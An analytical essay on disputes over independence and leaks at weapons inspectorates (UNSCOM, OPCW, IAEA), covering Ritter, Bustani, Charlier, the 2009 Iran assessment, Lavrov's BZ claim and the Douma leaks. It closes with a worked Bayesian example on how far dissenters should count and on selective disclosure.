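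Ritter was largely right in 1998 that Washington was holding inspections back, but wrong about what they would have found. After resigning, he said that Iraq had three nuclear devices that lacked only their fissile cores, and that it could rebuild its other programmes within six months. By June 2000 he had changed his mind, and argued in an article excerpted in SourceWatch's *Case for Iraq's Qualitative Disarmament* that one could have concluded as early as 1997 that Iraq was disarmed in every way that mattered. After the 2003 invasion, American-led search teams found no stockpiles of banned weapons and no active nuclear programme.

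He had complained that the United States was restraining the inspectors, and Iraq also used his letter in a way he cannot have wanted. Within days it wrote to the Security Council that his resignation confirmed American control over UNSCOM, including its schedule, according to the summary in the United Nations' *Letter dated 30 August 1998 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* (1998).

Much more damaging stories appeared in January 1999. Since early 1996, UNSCOM had been using commercial scanners to listen to the radio traffic of the units that guarded Saddam Hussein, because the same units moved the hidden weapons. British, Israeli and American analysts helped interpret the recordings. Ritter told the Boston Globe on the record that the UN had run this operation until the spring of 1998, when the Americans "bullied their way in and took it over" and stopped sharing what they heard.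 *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (Lynch, 1999) also quotes Butler, who called the charge that he had handed over control "completely false". Two days later, *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) reported that American and UN officials had confirmed that the United States had monitored the coded radio traffic, on and off, for nearly three years.

Some of the disclosures came from the top of the UN. Gellman (1999), in *Annan Suspicious Of UNSCOM Role*, quotes anonymous advisers to Secretary-General Kofi Annan. Annan did not supervise UNSCOM and disliked its more intrusive tactics. One adviser said Annan "would like to see the news media report this", and some acknowledged that he was trying to pressure Butler to resign. Annan's spokesman objected the same day to "so-called confidants" describing Annan's state of mind, according to the United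 Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence* (1999).

UNSCOM's leaders had known about the scanners, but in March *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N* (Gellman, 1999) described a second operation that American officials had hidden from them. UNSCOM watched more than 300 Iraqi sites by video camera, and from March 1996 a chain of radio relays carried the pictures to Baghdad. The American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives, and they hid antennas inside to intercept microwave messages between Iraqi commanders. Most of the messages had nothing to do with banned weapons. One inspector remarked that UNSCOM had no interest in the troop rotations of an Iraqi army corps. American officials had considered the risk of discrediting international arms control, but thought the operation was unlikely to be discovered.

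The story is probably true. In January, American officials categorically denied placing covert agents on UN teams, but in March the CIA, the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department all declined to repeat the denial. Butler's predecessor, Rolf Ekeus, did not believe the story. He pointed out that the relays stood in the open and that Iraqi technicians took them apart all the time, which is a reasonable objection to an account that relies heavily on anonymous sources.

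These disclosures came after UNSCOM's inspectors had left Iraq, so they did not end the inspections. The inspectors withdrew in December 1998, just before four days of American and British airstrikes, and Iraq refused to let them back. Butler told Scoblic that UNSCOM had lost the political support of the Security Council, where Russia, China and France had wanted to end the confrontation even before the hidden antennas became public. Still, the disclosures gave UNSCOM's opponents an accusation that was at least partly true, and made it harder for its supporters to argue that the same body should return.

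A panel that the Security Council set up that January found that UN inspections had eliminated "the bulk" of Iraq's banned programmes, according to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. The panel wanted future monitoring to be, if anything, more intrusive. But it also wanted the UN to use its own employees as inspectors wherever possible, instead of experts on loan from governments. Butler himself gave a good reason for this a few months later, when he told Scoblic that members of his staff had been passing information to their home governments, and that he was not talking about Americans. Inspectors had signed pledges not to do this.

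Butler left at the end of June 1999, and in December the Council replaced UNSCOM with a new body, UNMOVIC. Russia opposed any role in it for UNSCOM's people, according to the Jamestown Foundation, and objected to Ekeus as its head. UNSCOM's reputation for serving one government still counted against its former staff, even Ekeus, who said he had always opposed such spying.

### The dismissal of José Bustani, 2002

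Three years later the United States sought to remove the OPCW's first Director-General, José Bustani of Brazil. The dispute was over whether governments could remove the head of an inspectorate because they had lost confidence in him. It did not involve a dissenting inspector or a technical finding.

The ILO Administrative Tribunal's public *Judgment No. 2232* covers most of the story. In May 2000 the member states renewed Bustani's appointment by acclamation, a year before his first term ended. In February 2002 the United States asked him to resign, citing poor financial management, a lack of transparency and damage to staff morale. It then put a motion of no confidence to the Executive Council, where 17 states voted in favour, 5 voted against and 18 abstained. The motion fell well short of the required two-thirds of all Council members.

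The United States then called for a special session of the full Conference. On 22 April, 48 states voted to dismiss Bustani with immediate effect, 7 voted against and 43 abstained. Unlike the Council, the Conference needs two-thirds only of the members "present and voting", which leaves out abstentions (Stanič, 2004, *Bustani v. Organisation For the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*). So the motion passed easily, although fewer than half of the states present had supported it.

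Bustani argued that the Conference had given in to an American threat to withhold funding. He has long said that Washington's real motive was to stop him from bringing Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have sent OPCW inspectors there while the United States was preparing for war. The tribunal did not rule on either claim, or on whether he had managed the OPCW badly, because it could decide the case without doing so.

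The OPCW argued that the tribunal had no jurisdiction over the case. Its staff rules gave "staff members" the right to appeal against "administrative decisions", and in its view Bustani was not a staff member and his dismissal was a political decision. The judges disagreed on both points. They reasoned that ending an international civil servant's appointment early is an administrative act even if the motive is political. They also found that the OPCW could not expect him to use its internal appeals council first, since he would have been appealing to a body he used to oversee, with his successor making the final decision.

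On the merits, the judges found the stated reasons for the dismissal "extremely vague". They held that a fixed term protects the head of an organisation from political pressure, and that it could not do so if governments could end it whenever they liked. They said dismissal might be justified in exceptional cases of grave misconduct, but only after the person had had a chance to mount a defence before an independent and impartial body. Bustani had no such hearing. In July 2003 the tribunal set aside his dismissal and awarded him his salary to May 2005, €50,000 in moral damages and €5,000 in costs.

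A casenote, *The Bustani Case Before the ILOAT*, identifies a difficulty with this reasoning. The judges mostly treated the Director-General as just an employee, although he also has a constitutional role in the organisation. For an inspectorate, the tribunal's argument is still better than the reply a government could make, that states must be able to replace a leader they no longer trust, much as a parliament can replace a prime minister. A head whom the largest funders can remove at will has to consider their reaction before signing any report.

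But Bustani had not asked for his job back, and a successor was already running the OPCW, so the judgment cost the organisation some money but did not change the political result. Bustani later sided with the Douma inspectors. The OPCW had known this tribunal's views on due process for well over a decade when it punished Whelan without properly telling him the charges.

### Chris Charlier and the Iran file, 2006

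At the IAEA, a state under inspection got rid of an inspector without needing a vote. Chris Charlier, a Belgian with 25 years at the agency, had led its inspections in Iran since 2003. Iran refused him entry from April 2006. Writers agree on these facts but give three different accounts of why he lost the job.

Charlier gave his own account to the German newspaper Welt am Sonntag that July. The blog post *En måste artikel* (2006) reproduces the article in a rough machine translation. According to the article, Iran's chief nuclear negotiator, Ali Larijani, demanded Charlier's removal when the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, visited Tehran in April, and ElBaradei gave way. Charlier said he had not been allowed to see the Iran file since then, even in Vienna. He complained that Iranians with video cameras had followed his team everywhere. He also said it was very probable that Iran was doing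 nuclear work the agency knew nothing about.

The second account comes from staff of the US House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence. In *Recognizing Iran as a Strategic Threat* (2006), they wrote that ElBaradei had removed Charlier for allegedly raising concerns about Iranian deception and concluding that Iran wanted a bomb. They suggested that the agency might have an unstated policy against telling the whole truth about Iran.

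The IAEA answered with an angry letter, which the Acronym Institute's *IAEA brands US Report on Iran 'erroneous' and 'misleading'* (2006) dates to 12 September. According to BBC News' *US Iran report branded dishonest* (2006), it called that suggestion "outrageous and dishonest". The agency said that Iran had objected to Charlier, as the rules allow any state to do, and that he still headed a section investigating Iran.

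The congressional version is the weakest of the three. It omits Iran's objection, and a Democratic member of the committee said the report "was not ready for prime time". In *Iran's Nuclear Program*, Shire and Albright (2006), two independent analysts who shared the concern about Iran's nuclear work, found so many errors in the report's section on that work that they called for the report to be amended or withdrawn.

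Choosing between Charlier's account and the IAEA's is harder. UN officials quoted in Dawn's *Iran asks watchdog to remove official* agreed in July that he still led the team, but he could have kept the title without seeing the papers. One clue is that in January 2007 Iran asked the agency to take him off the file and reportedly also to stop him from seeing any reports on Iran, according to News Sniffer's *Iran rejects UN's chief inspector*. Iran would hardly have made the second request if it believed the IAEA had cut him off completely nine months earlier.

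The IAEA formally reassigned Charlier in February 2007. A senior diplomat told Reuters that he would head the section for Brazil and Argentina from April (*Senior atom inspector removed from Iran post*, 2007). The diplomat said ElBaradei made the change because a section head who could not enter Iran could not do the job, not to appease Iran. The diplomat also dismissed Iran's allegation that Charlier had passed confidential data to Western governments. Reuters reports that Iran declared Charlier unwelcome after a German newspaper quoted him. If Reuters means the July interview, it has the order wrong, because the ban was already three months old by then. The interview did annoy the IAEA's leadership, since inspectors were supposed to avoid the media, but the agency kept him as section chief for several months afterwards.

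Most likely, then, Iran vetoed him and the IAEA eventually gave up. This is less sinister than punishing an inspector for his conclusions, but colleagues could draw much the same lesson. The agency might have been able to keep him on the file as an analyst in Vienna, since a country's right to refuse an inspector entry does not obviously cover desk work.

Later events partly supported his suspicion. In September 2009 Iran disclosed a second enrichment plant, near Qom, though by its own account the project dated only from 2007. Iran also kept using its veto. In 2023 the IAEA condemned Iran for removing about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors there, but accepted that the safeguards agreement formally allowed this.

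### The unpublished assessment of Iran, 2009

Two years after Charlier's transfer, there was an argument at the IAEA about a paper that ElBaradei did not publish. Several of the agency's experts, including a nuclear weapons specialist, had written it to summarise and assess intelligence suggesting that Iran had studied how to build a nuclear warhead. The agency had been collecting this intelligence, much of it from the United States.

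Global Issues' *ElBaradei Foes Leak Stories to Pressure His Hand on Iran* (2009) describes how Western officials who wanted the material published briefed two news agencies in August to press ElBaradei to include it in his next report. He did not, and in September the Associated Press obtained the document. Jahn, in *Nuclear agency says Iran can make bomb*, reported that it appeared to be the "secret annex" that the United States, France, Israel and others accused ElBaradei of withholding. In it, the experts judged that Iran had "sufficient information" to make a bomb and, according to the Mail & Guardian's *IAEA secret report* (2009), that it had "probably tested" a key component. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Secret Iran nuclear report*, the document also included the code name of a project to fit a warhead inside a missile's nose cone.

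ElBaradei rejected the charge of suppression because the agency had not been able to authenticate the documents. Ynetnews' *IAEA denies it has proof Iran close to making bomb* reports that the agency responded to the leak by repeating that it had "no concrete proof" of a past or present weapons programme. Recent history also supported his position, since the IAEA had clashed with Washington over intelligence about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion and had been right.

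The account in ISIS (2009) is less dramatic than the phrase "secret annex" suggests. ISIS, a Washington institute that published longer excerpts in October, understood the text to be a working document and not necessarily a final report, and described a debate inside the agency about how much to make public. Governments also knew about some of the material already, because Olli Heinonen, the head of the IAEA's safeguards department, had shown member states an organisational chart of the alleged project at a briefing in February 2008.

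Common Dreams' *IAEA Conceals Evidence Iran Documents Were Forged* (2009) also discusses that briefing, but makes the opposite accusation, that the agency hid reasons to doubt the documents. Iran's ambassador, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, said he had told IAEA officials in 2008 that none of these supposedly top secret military papers had any security markings. The missing markings are worth asking about, but they are weak evidence of forgery, because a competent forger could easily have added a stamp. Within a few weeks, critics had accused the IAEA of hiding evidence against Iran and of hiding evidence in Iran's favour, both over the same documents.

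ElBaradei's public statements and the staff paper did not strictly contradict each other, because the experts were judging what was likely and he was saying what the agency could prove. But someone who read only the public reports would not have learned how worried the agency's specialists were. The OPCW left readers in a similar position when it omitted the toxicologists' doubts about Douma. ElBaradei could have published a short summary of the assessment along with the reasons for distrusting the documents, although the IAEA's name would have given unverified intelligence a good deal of authority.

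His successor, Yukiya Amano, published a similar report in November 2011. Its annex, "Possible Military Dimensions to Iran's Nuclear Programme", had almost the same title as the 2009 paper. In *Iran's Nuclear Program and the IAEA*, Zenko found the report remarkable for its scope and detail. Soltanieh called it "unbalanced, unprofessional and politically motivated", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Report says Iran nuclear weapons work continued til 2009*, and Iran dismissed the underlying intelligence as fabricated.

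The 2011 report does not prove that ElBaradei should have published in 2009, because by 2011 more than ten states had supplied information. In its final assessment, in December 2015, the IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003, that some activities had continued until 2009, and that none of the work had gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies. The experts were right that Iran had done weapons work, but the headlines about Iran being ready to build a bomb went beyond this evidence.

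### Comparing the cases

| Case | Direction of the alleged bias | Route of disclosure | Outcome for the person | Outcome for the finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ritter, 1998 | Towards avoiding a clash with Iraq | He released his resignation letter | Resigned; faced an FBI inquiry | Searchers found no stockpiles after 2003 |
| UNSCOM eavesdropping, 1999 | Towards American intelligence | Officials and Ritter spoke to reporters | Butler left when his term ended | Officials confirmed the radio monitoring, but not the hidden antennas |
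| Bustani, 2002 | Bustani alleged that states bowed to the United States | Formal votes and a court judgment | Dismissed; won damages | No technical finding at issue |
| Charlier, 2006 | Towards Iran | He gave a newspaper interview | Moved to another region | Iran disclosed a second enrichment plant in 2009 |
| IAEA assessment, 2009 | Towards Iran, though others alleged the reverse | Leaks to news agencies | ElBaradei left when his term ended | The IAEA published a similar annex in 2011 |

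The United States took part in all of these disputes, but its role varied. It restrained UNSCOM's inspections while using UNSCOM's equipment to spy, forced out one Director-General for alleged mismanagement, and accused another of protecting Iran. In 2009 the IAEA's head was resisting American pressure while his own experts largely agreed with the Americans, so readers who assumed that inspectorates serve Washington would have misjudged the agency.

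Governments and senior officials also did much of the leaking. Annan's advisers wanted Butler removed, and Western diplomats wanted the Iran assessment published. Dissenting experts without a powerful ally are probably less likely to get press coverage, so these few cases favour disputes that someone powerful wanted publicised.

These cases cannot show how often inspectors disagree or how their organisations usually respond, because they became public only when someone leaked, resigned, gave an interview or went to court. When a team leader listens to an objection and changes the text, outsiders see only the finished report. The OPCW dropped the redraft of its interim report on Douma after Whelan protested in June 2018, but the public would not know that his protest had partly succeeded if nobody had leaked the emails.

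## When does a leak inform the public, and when does it mislead?

The leaked emails about Whelan's protest gave outsiders true information that they could not have got any other way. Readers could see his complaint, compare the two drafts and follow the team's argument about trace levels. But a leak can mislead even when every word of it is genuine. In April 2018 Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, quoted a real laboratory result from another OPCW investigation but drew the wrong conclusion from it, and his audience had no way to tell.

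Whether a leak informs people depends largely on facts outside the document, such as what the leaker left out and whether the experts who kept quiet were free to object.

### Lavrov and the control sample

In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia and asked the OPCW to help identify the poison. Four laboratories analysed samples, and on 12 April the OPCW released a short summary confirming Britain's identification of the poison. The full report was secret, though every member state received a copy.

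Two days later Lavrov announced that a Swiss laboratory in Spiez had detected traces of BZ, a chemical that incapacitates people for days, along with its precursors. According to The Trench's *Novichok between opinion and fact*, he said that BZ had been in the arsenals of the United States, Britain and other NATO countries, and that the Soviet Union and Russia had never developed it. His claim about the Soviet Union was false, because it had its own variant. But most listeners would have concluded that the poison came from the West.

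The laboratory could not correct him because its contract with the OPCW required secrecy. Its spokesman said, "We cannot say or confirm or deny anything." On 18 April, Ahmet Üzümcü, then the Director-General, explained the finding in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018). He said that the Swiss laboratory had found a precursor of BZ in a control sample, which the OPCW's own laboratory had prepared as a quality check. The precursor had nothing to do with the samples from Salisbury.

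Lavrov was right that a laboratory had reported a chemical related to BZ. He left out, or perhaps did not know, that the chemical was in a control sample, which made the result irrelevant. Governments could not easily check, because the OPCW does not give them the laboratories' full reports, to protect the laboratories' identity. Üzümcü had begun the same meeting by saying that the Secretariat would not respond publicly to governments' statements, even critical ones. It was good that the OPCW published his closing remarks, because a few sentences about the control sample answered Lavrov completely and revealed very little.

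It is still unclear how Lavrov learned of the result. Britain's ambassador to the OPCW suggested that Russia might be hacking the laboratories, according to PBS's *Watchdog agency chief rejects Russian claim of 2nd nerve agent in Skripal*. Dutch intelligence had caught four Russian officers outside the OPCW's headquarters the day before Lavrov spoke, though this only became public later.

The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Remarks Minister of Defense, 4 October in The Hague* describes the operation. The four men worked for the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, and had flown in from Moscow on diplomatic passports. On 13 April they parked a rented Citroën at the hotel next to the OPCW, with its boot facing the OPCW and an antenna hidden under a jacket. Their equipment could break into the wifi network and intercept staff log-ins. Dutch agents stopped them that afternoon and escorted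 them out of the country. One of their laptops held research on the Spiez laboratory, and they had train tickets to Switzerland for 17 April. A Russian spokeswoman called the allegations "big fantasies" (DutchNews' *Russian attempt to hack chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague thwarted* (2018)).

Lavrov gave his speech before the planned trip to Switzerland, so the trip cannot have been his source. The men in the car park did not obtain the Douma documents either. The Dutch say they prevented the hack, and the Fact-Finding Mission (FFM) was only just assembling in Damascus. But the operation shows how much Russian military intelligence wanted the OPCW's secrets that spring.

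The Douma leaks appear to have come from insiders. Henderson later said the version of his study that appeared online was a review copy with his handwritten notes, which suggests someone had copied one of the paper versions he circulated for comment. Whelan showed internal emails and drafts to the Brussels panel a month before WikiLeaks began publishing such material.

### What Russia knew before the study leaked

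On 26 April 2019, more than two weeks before Henderson's study appeared online, Russia sent the OPCW a nine-page critique of the Douma report. *Russia issues new challenge to OPCW over Douma report* (al-bab, 2019) compares the critique with Henderson's study. Henderson had written that the "dimensions, characteristics and appearance of the cylinders" were inconsistent with a fall from an aircraft. Russia made the same argument, citing the cylinders' "parameters, characteristics and exterior". Henderson also saw a "higher probability" that someone had placed both cylinders by hand, which Russia called a "high probability".

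The wording is weaker evidence of copying than it looks. Russia's ambassador to the UN, Nebenzia (2019), circulated very similar arguments in *Letter dated 20 May 2019 from the Permanent Representative*. The arguments were translated from Russian, including the statement that the cylinders were "most likely placed" by hand, so a translator may account for some of the resemblance. Russia's claim about altitude was also far more extreme than Henderson's minimum of 500 metres. Russia said Syrian helicopters never flew below 2,000 metres over towns, so a cylinder would have landed at about 200 metres per second, a figure that ignores air resistance.

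Better evidence comes from Alexander Shulgin, Russia's ambassador to the OPCW. Nebenzia (2020) included Shulgin's January 2020 speech to a UN meeting among the papers sent to the Secretary-General in *Cartas idénticas de fecha 4 febrero de 2020 dirigidas al Secretario General*. Shulgin said that shortly before the Executive Council's session opened on 12 March 2019, "it became known" that the official report contradicted the FFM members responsible for the engineering. By his account, Russia knew about the dispute two months before the public did, around the time Arias first heard that a document might have got out.

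Shulgin did not say how this had become known, and he could have heard about the disagreement without having the study. But his remark and the critique together make it likely that someone had shown the Russians the study or told them a good deal about it.

The order of publication added to the confusion. The Russian Federation's *Request for Circulation of a Document* (2019) shows that the OPCW distributed the critique on 20 May, a week after the study had appeared. To anyone new to the subject, Russian experts and an OPCW engineer would have seemed to have reached the same conclusion independently. If the Russians had read Henderson first, their critique partly repeated his opinion.

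### From "higher probability" to "beyond reasonable doubt"

Henderson's written conclusions in February 2019 were fairly cautious. He wrote that "at this stage" his team could not be certain that the cylinders had come from an aircraft. He thought it more probable that someone had placed them by hand. He told Arias that he meant the study as a basis for discussion.

The Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media, which published it, was much more confident. According to al-bab, the group declared it "beyond reasonable doubt" that someone had staged the attack, and said that OPCW staff who had suppressed the evidence were, "unwittingly or otherwise, colluding with mass murder".

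The group did combine the study with its earlier arguments, but a "higher probability" means only that one explanation is likelier than the other, not that it has been proved. Staging the attack would also have required much more than carrying two cylinders upstairs. The group recognised this, which is why it alleged that the perpetrators had murdered at least 35 civilians to provide the bodies. Henderson's study could not support that allegation because it examined dents and holes rather than the victims.

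Others dropped the remaining qualifications. The World Socialist Web Site's *Leaked OPCW engineering report concludes alleged 2018 chemical attack in Syria was staged* (2019) attributes the group's conclusion to Henderson in its headline. The Institute for Public Accuracy's *Postol Newly Revealed Documents Show Syrian Chemical Attacks Were Staged* uses the plural "attacks", although the study concerned only Douma. Patrick Henningsen, founder of the website 21st Century Wire, wrote "So it's settled then" on Twitter.

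Henderson also became more certain. In his written statement of January 2020, he called his results "very clear and technically indisputable". Yet in the next paragraph he wrote that no side could claim to own the truth, and proposed that he and the FFM's three outside experts defend their work before other engineers. If they still disagreed, a panel of impartial experts would decide. Few of the people who quoted his study repeated this sensible proposal.

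Some activists were in touch with Russian officials, or thought they were. In 2021 the Commission for International Justice and Accountability, which collects evidence of war crimes in Syria, said it had posed as a Russian agent by email. A member of the Working Group had corresponded with this "agent" for months, apparently believing he was real. The commission also said that the group had tried to coordinate its publications with Russian diplomats, including Shulgin. The commission had its own quarrel with the group, and none of this shows who sent the envelope in 2019. But these contacts make it harder to regard the group's reading of the study as independent of Russia's.

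### Two meetings in New York

Russia had first asked for a briefing at the OPCW with everyone who had worked on Douma. According to Shulgin, the Executive Council voted this down in March 2019, after American representatives compared the idea to Stalin's trials. The comparison was overblown, but the briefing posed a real problem because inspectors would have had to defend their findings in front of Syria, whose air force was the obvious suspect, and Russia, Syria's main ally. Russia later told member states that such refusals "drove us to address the matter in New York" (OPCW (2020)).

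On 20 January 2020 Russia convened an Arria-formula meeting, an informal session where Security Council members hear outside speakers. Jean Pascal Zanders, a veteran chemical weapons researcher, told the Arms Control Association that delegates at the OPCW knew enough to limit the effect of Russia's campaign, but that the audience in New York would be less familiar with the evidence. According to al-bab's *Russia steps up its campaign to discredit OPCW investigations* (2020), the attacks on the Douma report were partly a pre-emptive strike against the Investigation and Identification Team, which was about to publish its first findings.

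Henderson spoke by video. Maxim Grigoriev, the head of a Russian foundation, appeared in person and presented testimony from 15 people filmed at the hospital in Douma, 10 residents of the building where people had died and some 300 neighbours. The official summary calls this "undisputable proof" that nobody had used chemical weapons. But Assad's government controlled the town by then, and medics from Douma have since said that officials threatened them into denying the attack.

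That summary came from Russia. Nebenzia had moderated the meeting, and afterwards he asked the UN to circulate the moderator's summary as a document of both the General Assembly and the Security Council, with the speeches and a letter from the Courage Foundation attached. The summary of an informal meeting therefore has an official UN document number, and a reader who sees it cited in a footnote could easily mistake it for the UN's own view.

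The same paper also informed people by making Henderson's full statement available. In it he made a serious allegation about the drafting of the interim report in the summer of 2018. He wrote that a staff member acting as mediator had told him that "the first floor", where the Director-General had his office, wanted the team "to make it sound like we found something". Henderson offered to identify the mediator in that person's presence. Nobody has confirmed the remark, but an investigator could have checked it by interviewing two people.

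The second meeting took place on 5 October 2020, when Russia held the Security Council presidency. Russia held the monthly briefing on Syria's chemical weapons in public, although it is usually private, and invited José Bustani to speak, according to Security Council Report's *November 2020 Monthly Forecast* (2020). Britain objected that he had left the OPCW too long ago to be relevant, and asked for a vote. Only China, Russia and South Africa voted to hear him. Belgium, Estonia, France, Germany, Britain and the United States voted against, and the other six members abstained.

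The way the Council framed the question decided the outcome. A procedural motion needs nine votes, and only three members voted to hear Bustani. A motion to exclude him would also have failed if only the six members who voted against hearing him had supported it. The United Nations' *Despite COVID-19, Efforts to Verify Destruction of Syria’s Chemical Weapons Stockpile Continue* records Nebenzia's comment that he had put the vote in the way Britain requested. It also records that Germany's ambassador referred to the 12 members who had rejected the speaker, a count that includes every abstention. Indonesia, one of the abstainers, had said it was critical to hear a variety of views.

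Britain's objection had some merit, since Bustani knew about Douma only from what the Brussels panel had seen. But the vote achieved little, because Nebenzia read out Bustani's statement himself and could now present it as something Western governments had tried to stop people from hearing. Letting Bustani speak and then asking him about the evidence would have tested his claims better.

### When "disinformation" is the wrong answer

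At both meetings, some delegates dismissed the criticism of the OPCW as part of a disinformation campaign. They had good reason to be suspicious. Lavrov had misused a laboratory result, the GRU had tried to break into the OPCW's network, and Russia was promoting the claim that the Douma attack was fake. al-bab argues that Russia did not care whether such claims were true, because its purpose was to leave people unsure what to believe.

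But Russia's motives are weak evidence of whether a particular complaint is accurate. The final report really had left out the German toxicologists' opinion, as the OPCW later acknowledged. Anyone who dismissed the whole affair as Russian propaganda would have missed that. The Working Group's writing also mixes unsound and sound claims. *How the OPCW's investigation of the Douma incident was nobbled* describes the Chief of Cabinet, a French diplomat, as the "effective boss" of the OPCW and calls the Director-General's role mostly ceremonial. But it also reasonably points out that the FFM had itself published an analysis of how the cylinders arrived, so the OPCW could not easily claim that the subject was outside the team's mandate.

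The label can also work as a threat inside the organisation. If managers treat a complaint as dangerous because Russia might use it, staff will find the most serious complaints hardest to make, and Russia may still use them, as it used Henderson's.

Secrecy made the rumours worse. al-bab's *Leaked document revives controversy over Syria chemical attacks* reproduces a statement that the OPCW issued three days after the study appeared. In it, the OPCW said that the FFM had taken all information into account, that it does not discuss individual staff, and that it could not give interviews. Without more information, people guessed, and some of the guesses were unflattering to Henderson, including an unconfirmed story that the FFM had turned him down and that the study was a side project to extend his contract.

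The three outside experts' reports are a clearer example. Russia asked the OPCW to publish them, and the OPCW refused for the sake of the experts' safety. Russia replied that it did not need their names, only their reasoning, but the OPCW refused again. Shulgin then told the UN meeting that Russia had begun to suspect the studies did not exist. This was probably more a debating point than a sincere belief, but the public had no way to refute it. The OPCW could have released the calculations without names, much as Üzümcü had explained the control sample without identifying a laboratory. In May 2019 it did publish written replies to Syrian and Russian questions (OPCW (2019)), but Shulgin dismissed them as mere formalities. By then, two months of refusals and one leak had given Russia enough material to call the FFM's work "an absolute failure" in a statement to the Council (OPCW (2019)).

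### How much should two dissenters count?

The public learned from the leaks that at least two people who had worked on Douma disagreed with the OPCW. An example with invented numbers shows why it is hard for an outsider to know what to conclude from that.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that an inspectorate's finding is wrong. Twenty experts have seen the evidence, and each decides independently whether to dissent. Each has a 5% chance of dissenting if the finding is right, because competent people sometimes make mistakes, and a 30% chance if it is wrong. On average, a correct finding produces one dissenter and a wrong one produces six.

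First, suppose the reader learns only that someone dissents. Dissent is almost certain if the finding is wrong, but it also happens 64% of the time when the finding is right. The news should therefore raise the reader's estimate of the chance that the finding is wrong from 10% to only about 15%.

Now suppose the reader learns that exactly two of the twenty dissent. There are 190 ways to choose two people out of twenty, so the chances of this are:

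- If the finding is right: 190 × 0.05² × 0.95¹⁸ ≈ 18.9%
- If the finding is wrong: 190 × 0.30² × 0.70¹⁸ ≈ 2.8%

Two dissenters are nearly seven times as likely if the finding is right as if it is wrong. By Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in light of evidence, the chance that the finding is wrong falls from 10% to about 1.6%. A reader who has heard about two dissenters should therefore trust the finding more.

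Finally, suppose that fear silences five of every six staff who would otherwise dissent. The chance that an expert speaks up is then about 0.8% if the finding is right and 5% if it is wrong. The same two dissenters raise the probability that the finding is wrong to about 65%.

| Dissenters out of 20 | Chance the finding is wrong if dissent is safe | Chance the finding is wrong if fear silences five in six |
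|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02% | 4.5% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 23% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 65% |
| 3 | 12% | 92% |
| 4 | 52% | 99% |

The dissenters count equally in both columns. Each one multiplies the odds that the finding is wrong by six, so two multiply them by 36. The columns differ because of the eighteen who say nothing. When dissent is safe, their silence is strong evidence for the finding and divides the odds by about 244, but when they are afraid, it divides them by only about 2.2.

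Outsiders can learn little from the number of dissenters unless they know how safe it was to dissent. A reader who thinks staff were equally likely to have felt safe or afraid to speak up should raise an estimate of 10% only to about 11% on hearing of two dissenters.

The argument about Douma was mostly over how many inspectors dissented. Henderson wrote of about 20 concerned inspectors, while Shulgin said the OPCW had admitted to one or two dissenting opinions. Neither number is very informative unless we also know how many people had seen the evidence and what would have happened to them if they had objected. The sanctions on Henderson and Whelan came later, so they cannot have silenced anyone in 2018. But they could deter OPCW inspectors from objecting in future investigations, which makes silence weaker evidence that inspectors agree.

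None of these percentages is an estimate for Douma. OPCW (2023) found that a Syrian helicopter dropped the cylinders, and the physical evidence behind that finding counts for far more than a tally of opinions.

The example also leaves out the influence experts have on one another. Henderson, for instance, showed his study to several colleagues before he submitted it. If the second dissenter just followed the first, the 65% would fall below 25%. Similarly, if the eighteen who stayed silent mostly deferred to their team leader, so that their silence counted as only six independent judgements, two dissenters would raise the 10% to about 39% even where dissent was safe.

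Experts also differ in competence. An engineer's doubts about a dent should count for more than a paramedic's, and the view of someone who has seen all the evidence should count for more than the view of someone who has seen part of it. The example also treats dissent as a simple yes or no, but Whelan at first objected to a draft that the OPCW never published.

### What the leaker leaves out

The example assumes that the reader gets an honest count. Leakers choose what to release, and a true but partial disclosure can push people in the wrong direction. With the numbers above, someone who wanted to discredit a sound finding would announce that an expert disagreed and not mention the other eighteen. Readers would move from 10% to 15% when the full facts should have taken them to 1.6%.

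In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), the economist Paul Milgrom analysed a seller who can prove how good a product is but may keep quiet. If buyers know that the seller has the information, they should assume that anything he withholds is bad, so he might as well reveal everything. Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that this reasoning fails when the audience cannot tell whether the other side has the information. Readers of the WikiLeaks documents were in that position. They could see Henderson's emails of February 2019 about delivering his study, but none that showed how the core team reached its final conclusions, and they could not know whether WikiLeaks had any.

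People also tend to be too trusting. In laboratory experiments by Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin (*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, 2021), players who received no information were not suspicious enough of those who had withheld it.

The same reasoning applies to the OPCW, and in one respect more strongly, because everyone knew that it had the engineers' reports and the toxicologists' opinions. But an inspectorate, unlike a used-car seller, has honest reasons to keep evidence secret, so its silence is weaker evidence that it has something to hide.

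Secrecy can make ordinary material look shocking, according to research on hack-and-leak operations. James Shires argues in *The Simulation of Scandal* (2020) that states use these operations to direct public moral judgement against a target. People reading private messages that someone wanted to keep from them are ready to find wrongdoing. An insider's leak can have the same effect. Hackers may also alter what they steal. In *Tainted Leaks* (2017), Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, documented how someone had edited a journalist's stolen files before publishing them. There is no sign of such editing in the Douma case, where the OPCW accepted that Henderson's study was genuine.

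Outsiders still find it hardest to learn how many people kept quiet out of fear. Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel address this in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019). In their model, an authority relies on a witness to report misconduct, and the wrongdoer can threaten to punish the witness. If the authority steps in only after a report, the wrongdoer knows when the witness has talked and can threaten to retaliate only in that case. An authority that responds too predictably to complaints can therefore receive none.

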